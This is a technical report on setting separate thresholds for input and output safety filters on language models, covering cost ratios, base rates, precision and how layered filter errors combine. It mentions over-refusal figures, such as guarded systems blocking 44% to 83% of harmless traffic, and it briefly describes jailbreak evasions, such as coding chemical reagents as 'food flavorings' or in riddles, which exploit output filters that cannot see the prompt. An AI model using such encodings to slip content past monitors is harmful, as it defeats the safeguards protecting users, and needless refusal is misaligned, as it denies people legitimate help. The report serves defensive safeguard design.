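# Setting separate thresholds for input and output safety filters

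## What the two filters see and what a threshold does

A safety filter for a language model is a classifier, often itself a language model, that scores how likely a piece of text is to be harmful. Companies that run chatbots commonly use two. An input filter, or prompt classifier, scores the user's prompt before the model answers. An output filter, or response classifier, scores the model's response, either before the user sees it or while it appears on the screen. Each filter acts when its score reaches a threshold. The operator can set the two thresholds, t_in and t_out, separately.

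Developers add filters because training alone does not make a model refuse reliably. Users get around the training with jailbreaks, which are prompting strategies that draw out content the model would otherwise withhold. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with and without an input filter and an output filter, using a large set of jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons. The model refused 14% of the attempts without the filters and more than 95% with them. Their concern was uplift, the increase in a person's ability to cause harm that comes from the model's help. They argue that a non-expert gains much uplift only from reliable, detailed answers that cover nearly all the steps of a process, so they concentrate on universal jailbreaks, which work on the vast majority of questions in a domain.

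### One request, from prompt to user

Suppose a user asks a chatbot which cleaning products become dangerous when mixed. The input filter first scores the prompt. If the score is at or above t_in, the filter acts, and in the simplest design the user gets a refusal and the model never runs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an openly available input filter, separates the classifier's signal from the enforcement decision, so the application may block the prompt, ask the user for clarification, log the prompt, or send it to a larger model or a human reviewer.

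If the input filter's score is below t_in, the prompt reaches the model, which may still refuse. Of the harmful requests that pass the input filter, the model answers a share r, its compliance rate. The output filter then scores the model's response, and the user receives it if that score is below t_out.

Many chatbots show a response word by word, which would not be possible if a filter had to wait for the last word. The output filter of Sharma and colleagues therefore produces a new score at every token (a word or a piece of one). Each score is an estimate, from the text so far, of whether the complete response will be harmful, and the system stops the stream once a score passes the threshold. Text already on the screen stays there. The researchers cut responses off where the filter would have stopped them, and a language model found harmful content in the text before the cutoff in 1.17%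 of the jailbreak attempts. In an earlier trial, an implementation error also let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output filter had flagged a response.

### What each filter can and cannot know

The input filter has the question and no answer. The one about cleaning products may come from a parent with small children or from someone who wants to make a toxic gas, and the model may reply with safety advice or with a recipe. A score on the prompt is therefore partly a forecast of what the model will do with it. Li and Zhan (2026), in *Safe Responses Matter*, set out four cases for models that take both images and text:

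- a harmless prompt with a harmless response
- a harmful prompt that the model refuses
- a harmful prompt that the model answers with a warning or a reference to the law
- a harmful prompt with a harmful response

Only the last of these puts harmful content in front of the user, but an input filter that detects harmful prompts will block the refusal and the warning too. Li and Zhan argue that a filter without access to the response has to treat every risky prompt as if the response will be harmful, and they see this as the main cause of over-refusal. The term usually means refusing or blocking legitimate requests, whether the model or a filter does it. Li and Zhan apply it to any block on an output that would have been harmless, including when a filter stops a harmful prompt that the model would have refused. From here on, this report uses the narrower meaning, under which such a block is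 redundant but not an over-refusal.

Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, measured how much input filters duplicate the model's own refusals. He put each of 647 harmful requests into three wordings, from blunt to indirect, and checked that the intent stayed the same. Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT answered 12 of the requests in the blunt wording and 340 in the indirect one. Most of the answers it gave only to softer wording were harmful when graded against the original request. Four text classifiers, each with its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary prompts, were also weakest on indirect wording. Llama Guard 3 caught 26% of the indirect requests that the model refused and 4% of those it answered. gpt-oss-safeguard, the best of the four on the answered requests, caught 63% and 55% respectively. A catch rate on a list of harmful prompts can therefore overstate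 an input filter's value, because the model would have refused many of the caught requests anyway. These results come mainly from one model and single English prompts, though the main pattern held for a second model.

The output filter has the model's response, so there is no need to predict whether the model will comply, but it may not have the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe attackers who exploited this by telling the model to refer to chemical reagents as "food flavorings", or to answer in riddles whose key was in the prompt. Read alone, such a response looks like a recipe or a poem. Sharma and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem and trained their input filter to block prompts that set up such a code. Cunningham and colleagues went further and used an exchange classifier, which reads the response together with the prompt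 that produced it.

Google's guidance for developers gives the filters similar roles, with input filters often targeting adversarial attacks and output filters catching policy violations that the model's safety training failed to prevent.

### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

Moving a filter's threshold changes which scores count as too high, but not the scores themselves. Suppose an input filter gives a chemistry homework question a score of 0.35, a disguised request for a poison 0.50, and a blunt request for the same poison 0.95. With the threshold at 0.80, the filter stops only the blunt request. At 0.40 it stops both requests for poison, and at 0.30 it stops the homework question as well.

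Any single decision by a filter has one of four outcomes.

| | Score at or above the threshold: the filter blocks | Score below the threshold: the filter passes |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful content** | Correct block (true positive) | Miss (false negative) |
| **Harmless content** | False block (false positive) | Correct pass (true negative) |

Two rates summarise the table. The miss rate, m, is the share of harmful content that the filter lets through. The false-block rate, f, is the share of harmless content that it blocks. The input filter's rates are m_in and f_in, and the output filter's are m_out and f_out. The true-positive rate is the share of harmful content that the filter catches, or 1 − m. Karne calls this "recall". *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) uses "power" for the true-positive rate and "false alarm rate" for f.

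Lowering the cutoff never raises m and never lowers f. The trade-off between them depends on how well the scores separate harmful from harmless content, which no choice of cutoff can improve. But a badly placed cutoff can cause avoidable errors even when the scores separate the two well. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, tested a commercial text-safety service on synthetic messages; a software company funded the study. For gambling harm, the service's risk scores perfectly separated harmful from harmless English messages, but its recommendations to act missed 14.4% of the harmful ones. A cutoff between the two groups' scores would have caught them all with no false blocks on that test set.

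### What "stricter" means

From here on, a stricter threshold means a lower cutoff score, so the filter blocks more. For example, an output threshold of 0.3 is stricter than one of 0.6 on the same filter. Comparing thresholds across different classifiers takes more care, because a score of 0.5 may not mean the same thing on both.

The convention needs stating because products use the same words for opposite levels of strictness. AWS's *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses "High" for the strength of the filter, so it is the strictest setting and blocks even content that the classifier rates as harmful with low confidence. In the Gemini API, according to Google's *Safety settings*, "high" refers to the rating that content must reach before the filter acts, so "block_only_high" is the least strict setting short of turning the filter off. In Microsoft's moderation setting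 for its Windows AI interfaces, "low" is stricter than the default "medium" because the label roughly indicates how severe content can be and still get through. Someone who keeps the setting "high" when switching products may end up with nearly the opposite level of strictness.

Research papers also use these terms inconsistently. Karne uses "loosening the threshold" to mean letting a filter flag up to 10% of harmless prompts instead of 0.1%, which is a stricter threshold as defined above. Li and Zhan call guardrails "stringent" when they block more, which matches that definition. Sharma and colleagues use "stricter criterion" to mean a more demanding test for counting a response as a successful jailbreak, which is unrelated to blocking.

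### Why most blocks can be wrong

A filter with small error rates can still be wrong most of the times it acts if few requests are harmful. The base rate, π, is the share of requests that are harmful, and it may be very low on an ordinary chatbot.

Take a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and a filter that catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 90 of them. The other 999,900 are harmless, and it blocks about 1,000 of those. For each harmful request that it stops, it blocks about eleven harmless exchanges. The share of blocks that are correct is the filter's precision:

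precision = π(1 − m) / [π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f]

Here it comes to about 8%.

The formula also shows that reducing false blocks would raise precision more than catching the remaining harmful requests. If the filter caught all 100 harmful requests with the same false-block rate, its precision would rise only to 9%. If it still caught 90 but wrongly blocked 0.01% instead of 0.1%, precision would reach 47%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such a system.

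The same arithmetic applies to detectors for language models. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for monitors that try to predict bad behaviour, gives an example in which only 44% of flagged queries are malicious, even though it assumes a base rate of 8%, far above 1 in 10,000. Test sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items hide this problem. In Tuzhykov's study, the service's precision on English messages about social engineering (talking people into giving up money or access) was 95.7% on a roughly balanced set. Precision would fall to about 18% at a base rate of 1% with the same measured error rates, and Tuzhykov's cautious lower bound, which allows for the small sample, is 8.3%.

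*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) evaluates detectors that watch AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools) for signs that an attacker has taken control. One detector had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen attack outscored a randomly chosen harmless case 88% of the time. With attacks at 2% of cases and a threshold meant to catch 80% of them, it gave 12.2 false alerts for every true one on the study's mix of harmless cases. Its precision, the share of alerts that were real attacks, was therefore 7.6%. Precision was 11.7% on ordinary harmless cases alone and 3.9% on harmless cases chosen to be difficult. So f depends on both the filter and the traffic, and an operator who takes it from someone else's test set may use a value several times too high or too low.

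A filter with low precision can still be worth using. Eleven false blocks for each harmful response stopped may be acceptable if that response would have given working help with a nerve agent, but not if it would have been a rude joke. The threshold depends on how bad a false block is compared with a missed harmful response.

### Two cutoffs to set

An operator with two filters has to choose two thresholds. Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, the documentation for one of its platforms for building AI applications, describes settings that customers can choose separately for prompts and responses, with both set to medium by default. Equal settings are easy to explain, but nothing about the pipeline makes the same level right for both filters.

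There are reasons to expect the best cutoffs to differ, and some of them conflict. A stricter t_out makes sense because a harmful response that gets past the output filter reaches the user, whereas a harmful request that gets past the input filter may still be refused by the model or blocked at the output. The output filter also scores the response itself, so its blocks need not rest on a prediction of what the model will write. But the input filter and the model's refusals remove many harmful cases before the output filter runs. Harmful content may therefore be rarer among the responses it scores than among the prompts, in which case a larger share of its blocks will be false at given error rates. Where each cutoff should lie depends on how large these effects are.

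## How the costs of the two errors fix a threshold

The simplest case is a single filter that makes the last decision before a response reaches the user, as an output filter normally does. C_H is the cost of delivering one harmful response, and C_B is the cost of blocking one harmless exchange.

### The rule for the last check

Suppose that a response with a given score has probability p of being harmful. If the filter passes it, the expected cost is p × C_H. If the filter blocks it, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_B. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

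p × C_H > (1 − p) × C_B

Solving for p gives the cutoff:

t* = C_B / (C_B + C_H)

| Cost of a miss, in false blocks (C_H / C_B) | Cutoff on p | Block if at least this share of such responses is harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 in 2 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 0.0099 | 1 in 101 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 1 in 1,001 |

If a miss costs as much as 100 false blocks, the filter should block a response that is 98% likely to be harmless. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001), the usual source for the rule, similarly notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large credit card transaction that is probably legitimate. The cutoff for the probability of harm can also lie above 0.5, as it might for a filter against mildly rude jokes. In an example from the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a false positive costs four times as much as a false negative, so the cutoff is 0.8.

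The formula leaves out the costs and benefits of correct decisions. Elkan's full version includes them, and it reduces to the same formula if C_H is how much more it costs to deliver a harmful response than to block it, and C_B is how much more it costs to block a harmless response than to deliver it. He warns against measuring costs from different baselines. For example, an operator doubles C_B by mistake if they count a useful answer as a gain when the filter passes it and its loss as a cost when the filter blocks it.

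Only the ratio of the two costs affects the cutoff, so an operator can decide how many false blocks are as bad as one miss without putting a dollar figure on either error. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026), which studies filters that keep planted documents out of the material an AI system retrieves, calls this ratio "a governance input", meaning that someone responsible for the system has to choose it, because the filter's scores contain no information about it. The paper tries values of 1, 5, 10 and 20.

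The ratio can also differ between items. In Elkan's example, approving a fraudulent transaction costs the bank the amount of the transaction. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) notes that each record can then have its own threshold. For a chatbot, this is a reason to set different thresholds for weapons and insults.

All of this assumes a calibrated score, meaning one that equals the true frequency of harm among items given that score. Many classifiers rank items well but give poor probabilities, and for one such family Elkan advises finding the working cutoff by experiment. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out that calibration matters only at the cutoff, since for any other item it is enough to know whether it ranks above or below. But when a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the cutoff is very low. With a cutoff of 0.0099, the operator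 needs a score that separates responses with a 1 in 100 chance of harm from those with a 1 in 200 chance, and checking such small frequencies takes a lot of labelled data.

### Where the base rate enters

The formula for t* does not contain the base rate π, although π had a large effect on precision. The reason is that p already includes it. By Bayes' theorem, the odds that a response is harmful are

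p / (1 − p) = Λ × π / (1 − π)

Here Λ is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the score is for harmful content than for harmless content. Substituting this into the cost rule gives a second version of it. The filter should block when

Λ > (C_B / C_H) × (1 − π) / π

The left side measures how well a score separates harmful from harmless content, and the right side contains the costs and the base rate. Suppose missing a harmful response is 100 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. If 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, the filter should block only at scores that are at least 100 times as probable for harmful content as for harmless content. If 1 in 100 is harmful, the required likelihood ratio drops to 0.99, so even an uninformative score, which has a ratio of 1, justifies a block.

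An operator who uses the first version can make a large error by taking p from the wrong population. Suppose a developer calibrates a filter on a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. On that set, 99% of the responses that score 0.99 are harmful. In traffic where only 1 response in 10,000 is harmful, just under 1% of the responses with that score are harmful. For a cost ratio of 100, the cutoff of 0.0099 therefore corresponds to a score of about 0.99 from this filter. An operator who set the filter's score threshold to 0.0099 would block almost any response with even a slight sign of risk.

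Elkan proves a formula for converting probabilities from one base rate to another. The formula assumes that harmful items look the same in both populations, and that harmless items do too. Attackers who change their wording break that assumption. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* identifies calibration at the deployment base rate as the one of its assumptions that fails in practice.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the likelihood-ratio version to another AI safety decision, whether to release or delay a model. If an unsafe release is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, and the prior odds are even, release is justified only if clean test results are at most a hundredth as probable for an unsafe model as for a safe one. That requires a sample of at least 915 if the harm rate is 1 in 100, and at least 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

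There is also a geometric version. Plot the true-positive rate, 1 − m, against the false-block rate, f, for every possible threshold. Statisticians call the result the ROC curve, and its slope at any point equals the likelihood ratio of the score at that threshold. De Paula, Mouriño and Domingues (2026), in *Parametric ROC Analysis and Optimal Cutoff Selection*, write the expected cost per item, which in the notation used here is

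π × m × C_H + (1 − π) × f × C_B

Total cost is lowest at a threshold where its derivative is zero. At that point the slope of the ROC curve equals (C_B / C_H) × (1 − π) / π. As the operator lowers the threshold from the top, each extra false block at first adds a lot of detection, and later adds less. The operator should stop where the value of a little more detection equals the cost of the false blocks that come with it. This point is unique if higher scores always mean a higher likelihood ratio. Otherwise several thresholds can satisfy the equation, and the operator has to compare their total costs.

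### The break-even ratio

Operators often have only a few settings and no calibrated score, but they can still use the cost rule by counting errors. In the earlier example, 100 of a million exchanges are harmful, and the filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. A second, stricter setting might catch 98% and wrongly block 2%.

Moving to the stricter setting cuts misses from 10 to 2 and raises false blocks from about 1,000 to about 20,000. That is about 19,000 more false blocks to prevent 8 misses, a break-even ratio of about 2,375 to 1. The change is worthwhile only if one miss does more harm than that many false blocks.

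The comparison has to be with the next-best setting. Compared with no filter at all, the stricter setting prevents 98 misses for 20,000 false blocks, or about 204 per miss. An operator who thinks that a miss costs 500 false blocks might conclude from this that the stricter setting is worthwhile. It does beat having no filter, but the first setting is much cheaper than either, as the total costs show (in units of one false block):

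| Setting | Misses | False blocks | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 500 | Total if a miss costs 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| 90% caught, 0.1% falsely blocked | 10 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 6,000 | 51,000 |
| 98% caught, 2% falsely blocked | 2 | 20,000 | 20,020 | 21,000 | 30,000 |

The first setting has the lowest cost for any cost ratio between about 11 and 2,375, so a very rough estimate of the ratio is often enough to choose between the available settings. Knowing only which error is worse does not seem to be enough here, since a miss is the worse error across the whole range from 11 to 5,000 and the best setting still changes within it. Smits (2010), in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio*, argues instead that decision theory needs only a qualitative indication of which error it is more important to avoid.

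The break-even ratio depends on the base rate. If 1% of the exchanges were harmful, the stricter setting would prevent 800 misses but add about 18,800 false blocks, so it would be worthwhile if a miss were more than about 24 times as bad as a false block. The same filter could therefore need the stricter setting on a service that attracts many attackers and the looser one on a homework helper.

### Cost ratios that nobody chose

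Many developers choose the threshold that maximises a standard performance measure instead of weighing the costs of the two errors. Three common measures are accuracy (the share of all decisions that are correct), the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and the true-positive rate) and the Youden index (the true-positive rate minus the false-block rate). In the example above, each measure is highest at a different threshold.

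| Setting | Accuracy | F1 | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | **99.99%** | 0 | 0 |
| 90% caught, 0.1% falsely blocked | 99.90% | **0.15** | 0.899 |
| 98% caught, 2% falsely blocked | 98.00% | 0.01 | **0.960** |

Accuracy counts every error equally, so maximising it means using a cost ratio of 1 and a cutoff of 0.5. Elkan notes that standard learning algorithms do this by default. Because so few exchanges are harmful, having no filter is the most accurate policy in the table.

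The Youden index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of 1. Setting the slope in the cost rule to 1 gives C_H / C_B = (1 − π) / π, so the rarer harmful content is, the higher the implied cost of a miss relative to a false block. Smits shows that at a prevalence of 25%, one missed case counts as much as three false alarms, and at 75%, one false alarm counts as much as three missed cases. At 1 harmful exchange in 10,000, a miss counts as much as 9,999 false blocks. Youden claimed in his original article that the index makes the two errors equally undesirable, but this is true only when half of the cases are positive.

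For COVID-19 antibody tests, de Paula and colleagues found that a cutoff based on costs and prevalence reduced the estimated cost of errors by up to 63% relative to the Youden cutoff. Smits, however, defends the Youden index for screening a population where few people are ill and a positive result only sends someone to a doctor. A safety filter is in a similar position if its flag only triggers another check, but not if the flag ends the conversation.

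Research on safety filters uses the Youden index too. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) used it to select what they call the "optimal" threshold for three toxicity classifiers, on a test set of 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. On such a balanced set, the threshold is optimal if the two errors cost the same. They were looking for formal safety guarantees and did not propose the threshold for any product. But an operator who applied it to ordinary chatbot traffic would accept a cost ratio in the thousands without considering it.

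Choosing the cutoff that maximizes F1 implies a cost ratio that depends on how well the classifier performs. Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014), in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, prove that for calibrated scores this cutoff is half of the highest F1 the classifier can reach. A miss then counts as much as 2 / F1 − 1 false blocks, where F1 is that highest value. For a filter whose best F1 is 0.15, the cutoff is about 0.075 and a miss counts as much as about 12 false blocks. If the developer improves the filter until its best F1 is 0.80, the cutoff rises to 0.40 and a miss counts as much as only 1.5 false blocks, even though a miss does the same harm as before.

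Lipton and colleagues also show that whether an item gets flagged can depend on the other items in the batch. In the extreme case where a classifier gives every item the same score, flagging everything maximises F1. F1 can still help in comparing classifiers, but it is a poor basis for a threshold when the operator has any view about costs.

### Capping one error instead

Some operators cannot decide or agree on how many false blocks are as bad as one miss. They can use the Neyman-Pearson formulation, which caps one error rate and minimises the other. To cap false blocks, the operator picks a limit such as f ≤ 0.1% and looks for the lowest miss rate within it. For a single filter, the lowest cutoff that meets the limit achieves this. The operator can find that cutoff from scores on harmless traffic, without knowing the error costs or the base rate.

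Huang (2026), in *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification*, explains the appeal of capping an error rate with disease screening, where errors cause anxiety and pain that are hard to put a number on. He traces the practice in statistics back to 1950. According to *Non-splitting Neyman-Pearson Classifiers* (2021), it reached classification theory only in the 2000s, supported by the much older Neyman-Pearson lemma. The lemma shows that the best rule under such a cap is again a cutoff on the likelihood ratio. Minimising cost and capping an error rate therefore lead to points on the same ROC curve, but differ in how the operator picks the point.

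The operator has to decide which error to cap. Doctors who screen for a serious disease may insist on catching 95% of cases and then reduce false alarms as far as they can. Companies that run safety filters tend to limit false alarms first. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) reports that production filters run at a small false-positive rate to avoid blocking harmless traffic. It also reports that one filter, which reasons before it gives a verdict, kept only about a tenth of its recall when false positives were limited to 1%. Because 99.8% of that filter's scores sit at zero or one, there is almost no room to adjust its threshold.

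In *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models*, Messoudi and Mansar (2026) limit a different quantity, the share of allowed items that are harmful, and allow as many items as they can within that limit. They consider a false negative the critical failure, so limiting what gets through is a natural choice. But the limit has to suit the base rate. Between 44% and 67% of the test items in their moderation and safety data were harmful, and they tried limits from 5% to 50%. On traffic with 1 harmful request in 10,000, an operator could meet even the 5% limit by allowing everything.

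A cap on either error rate also implies a cost ratio. In the worked example, a limit of 0.1% on false blocks selects the first setting, and a requirement to miss no more than 2% of harmful responses selects the second. The second limit means accepting about 2,375 false blocks for each further miss prevented, although both limits sound reasonable. Anyone who sets a cap should work out the ratio it implies and ask whether they would defend it.

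Minimising expected cost is more defensible than capping false blocks when the operator can roughly estimate the cost ratio and has a fair idea of the base rate. It also adjusts the threshold when the base rate changes. If a wave of attacks raises the base rate from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, the required likelihood ratio falls about a hundredfold, whereas a cap on false blocks leaves the threshold unchanged.

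A cap on an error rate is easier to defend when the limit comes from outside, such as from a contract, a regulation or the number of human reviewers available, or when the base rate is unknown. It also gives users and regulators a rate they can check, whereas minimising cost provides no explicit control over either error rate (*Imbalanced classification*, 2020). An operator who needs the cap to hold in use has to aim for a tighter one on the training data. In Huang's simulations, classifiers tuned to catch exactly 95% of cases in their training data caught fewer than 95% of new cases on average.

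## How the errors of two filters in series combine

If a system blocks every exchange that either filter flags, a harmful response gets out only when both filters miss, but a single mistaken flag blocks a harmless exchange. Adding a second filter therefore lowers the share of harmful requests that succeed and raises the share of harmless requests that the system blocks.

### Misses multiply and false blocks add

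A harmful request succeeds if the input filter misses it, the model answers it and the output filter misses the answer. If these events are independent, the share of harmful requests that succeed is

r × m_in × m_out

A harmless exchange gets through only if both filters pass it, so the share that the system blocks is

1 − (1 − f_in)(1 − f_out) = f_in + f_out − f_in × f_out

Suppose the model answers 20% of the harmful requests that reach it. The input filter misses 30% of harmful prompts and wrongly blocks 0.5% of harmless ones. The output filter misses 10% of harmful responses and wrongly blocks 0.2% of harmless ones. The last two columns assume a million requests, 100 of them harmful.

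| Filters in use | Harmful requests that succeed | Harmless exchanges blocked | Harmful responses delivered | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Input only | 6% | 0.5% | 6 | about 5,000 |
| Output only | 2% | 0.2% | 2 | about 2,000 |
| Both | 0.6% | 0.7% | 0.6 | about 7,000 |

The product f_in × f_out is only 0.001%, so for practical purposes the two false-block rates add.

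A filter prevents fewer additional harmful responses when another filter already catches most of them. On its own, the input filter prevents 14 harmful responses and causes about 5,000 false blocks, or roughly 360 false blocks per harmful response prevented. If the output filter is already running, adding the input filter prevents only 1.4 more harmful responses and causes almost the same number of false blocks, or roughly 3,600 per harmful response prevented. An operator who evaluates the input filter only in isolation would miss this tenfold difference.

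The multiplication is exact, even without independence, if each rate is measured only on the cases that earlier stages let through. The rate r is defined this way, since it counts only requests that pass the input filter. Multiplying rates from separate tests can give a wrong result. In Karne's experiment, for example, Gemma answered 53% of all indirectly worded requests, but the rate works out at about 59% among those that Llama Guard 3 let through, because that filter mostly caught requests that Gemma refused.

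### When both filters miss the same things

Suppose both filters could score every harmful exchange. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact formula for how often two safeguards fail together. In the notation used here, the share that both filters miss is

m_in × m_out + ρ × √[m_in(1 − m_in) × m_out(1 − m_out)]

Here ρ is the correlation between the two filters' misses. If ρ is zero, the combined miss rate is the product of the two filters' miss rates. With the example's miss rates of 30% and 10%, 3% of harmful exchanges get past both filters when ρ is zero, and 6.4% do when ρ is 0.25. If the model answers 20% of harmful requests regardless of the filters' decisions, the share that succeeds rises from 0.6% to 1.3%.

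The overlap is complete when the input filter also misses everything that the output filter misses. With these unequal rates, the correlation is then about 0.51, the highest possible. In this case, 10% of harmful exchanges get past both filters, and 2% of harmful requests succeed, as many as with the output filter alone. The input filter prevents no harm but still blocks 0.5% of harmless prompts. Two filters that each miss 10% together miss 1% if they are independent and 10% if they miss the same items.

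Overlap among false blocks helps the operator only slightly. If the input filter wrongly blocks everything that the output filter would have wrongly blocked, the system's false-block rate is 0.5% instead of 0.7%. In this example, complete overlap in both misses and false blocks more than triples the harm and removes less than a third of the false blocks.

Medical statisticians have long studied the same rule, which they call "believe the positive": diagnose the disease if either test is positive. (In medicine, "serial testing" usually means giving the second test only to people who test positive on the first.) Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests*, show the effect of correlated errors using a stool test for bowel cancer that patients took twice. The first test caught 90% of cancers and gave a false alarm for about 10% of people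 without cancer. If the errors had been independent, the two tests together would have caught 99% of cancers and given false alarms for 18.9% of people without cancer. Instead, they caught 90% and gave false alarms for 13.6%. The second test did not find the one cancer that the first had missed, but the data included only ten cancers.

According to *Two-test algorithms for infectious disease diagnosis*, if two tests are positively dependent, the second is less sensitive among people who tested negative on the first. Likewise, an output filter's miss rate on harmful exchanges that got past the input filter can be well above its miss rate on its own test set. People assume independence partly for convenience. *Aggregating multiple test results to improve medical decision-making* notes that the assumption simplifies the mathematics and that manufacturers typically do not report dependencies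 between tests.

### How much safeguards overlap in practice

Developers often build both filters from the same materials. Sharma and colleagues fine-tuned both of theirs from the same language model, on synthetic examples generated from one "constitution", a written list of permitted and restricted content. If the list omits a kind of harm, both filters may miss it, even though Sharma and colleagues describe them as layers that cover each other's gaps. The input filter's extra training against coded answers should reduce the overlap in what they miss.

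Using different language models for the two filters may not make their errors independent. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, even after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy. That evidence comes from general test questions, but it may apply to safety filters because many of them are language models.

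Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly measured the overlap in errors among checks that approve or block an AI agent's actions before they run. The test set had 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. Some checks were language models acting as judges, and one was a fixed list of text-matching rules.

| Pair of checks | Missed alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
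|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The two judges together let through nearly five times as much as multiplying their miss rates predicts, while the rules and the judge together let through very close to the predicted amount. Yang also found that a check's accuracy alone was a poor guide to how much it adds. An extra set of rules cut the rule list's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but it caught nothing new that any group of three judges had missed. These checks all read the same text, while input and output filters read different texts, so their misses could overlap less.

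Filters trained on the same data can still share fewer errors if they use different kinds of signal. Cunningham and colleagues combined a separate classifier model with a probe, a small classifier that reads the guarded model's internal activity. The probe's scores correlated less with the classifier's than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a classifier's lowered attack success much more than combining two classifiers did. Lower correlation also helps under a rule that blocks when either filter flags, although this study averaged scores instead.

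Researchers disagree about why safeguards fail together. Some requests may be hard for any filter. Yang attributes between 32% and 62% of the judges' overlap to difficulty, depending on how it is measured, and does not treat the rest as proof of a shared weakness. Among the seven safeguards Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, difficulty explained 71% of the association within pairs that did not include the guard model, a classifier trained to judge prompts and responses. *Great Models Think Alike* found only slightly more similarity on harder questions. The cause matters because replacing one filter with a different model will help less if the same requests are hard for both.

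Testing the filters separately is not enough to show how they perform together. Alotaibi and Ahmed estimated the performance of their full stack from tests of single safeguards. Their estimate of the attack success rate was too low in every comparison precise enough to tell. They also estimated that the stack would refuse 60% of harmless prompts, but it refused 83%. Positively correlated errors would have made the refusal estimate too high instead. A more likely explanation is that some of their safeguards change the prompt or how the model responds to it, which changes the input to later safeguards. This should be less of a problem with two ordinary classifiers that only score text.

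Independence is even harder to rely on when attackers can adapt to each filter and look for requests that defeat both. The filters' misses can then overlap much more than they do on a fixed test set. Yang did not measure adaptive attacks, and he warns against reading his results as evidence of protection against someone who targets the whole stack. A filter's own miss rate can also change with the attacker. The guard model that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested held attack success to 3% against one automated attacker and 19% against another. But a request reworked to get past one filter may be easier for the other to catch, so measuring what the combined system lets through requires attacking it as a whole.

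### What each layer added in one test

Sharma and colleagues compared their components on a random tenth of the queries from a programme that paid outsiders to break an early version of their system. They counted an attack as successful if the answer was at least half as detailed as one from a model without safety training.

| Configuration | Attack success | Reduction from the row above |
|---|---|---|
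| Model without safety training | about 16% | |
| Model with safety training | about 14% | about an eighth |
| Safety training and input filter | 2% | about six sevenths |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% | three quarters |

Safety training made little difference on these queries. The success rate was low even without it, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of their questions to get past the safeguards. The input filter lowered the success rate by 12 percentage points and the output filter by another 1.5, but the output filter could only act on attacks that had passed the input filter. It missed about 25% of those.

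The comparison shows that the output filter adds protection behind the input filter, but not how much the input filter adds in front of the output filter. It also doesn't establish that the input filter is eight times as valuable, because the written results include no test of the output filter alone, so the overlap between the two is unknown. If the output filter would have caught everything the input filter caught, attack success with the output filter alone would have been 0.5%, and the input filter would have added nothing. If it would have caught none of those attacks, success would have been 12.5%. If its 25% miss rate applied to all the attacks, success would have been 3.5%.

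The attackers also wrote these queries against the system with both filters, and attackers facing only one might have tried something else. The early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so its success rates do not show how well two filters work at thresholds a public chatbot could use.

### One allowance for false blocks

A user whose harmless question is blocked does not care which filter blocked it, so it makes sense to cap false blocks for the whole system. Sharma and colleagues did this when they searched for a pair of thresholds. One of their limits allowed the two filters together to raise the false positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on a set of longer conversations.

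The two filters share such a cap. Suppose the operator will accept false blocks on 0.7% of harmless exchanges. If the input filter wrongly blocks 0.5%, the output filter can add about 0.2%. If the operator then makes t_in stricter and f_in rises to 0.6%, the output filter can add only 0.1%, so the operator has to loosen t_out. The next table extends the earlier example with invented miss rates, keeping r at 20% and errors independent.

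| f_in | f_out | m_in | m_out | Harmful requests that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 0.1% | 28% | 14% | 0.78% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 30% | 10% | 0.60% |
| 0.3% | 0.4% | 36% | 7% | 0.50% |
| 0.1% | 0.6% | 50% | 6% | 0.60% |

The filters wrongly block harmless users at about the same rate in every row, but they let through more than one and a half times as much harm with the top row's settings as with the third's. In the top row, the operator has lowered the input filter's miss rate by two percentage points but raised the output filter's by four.

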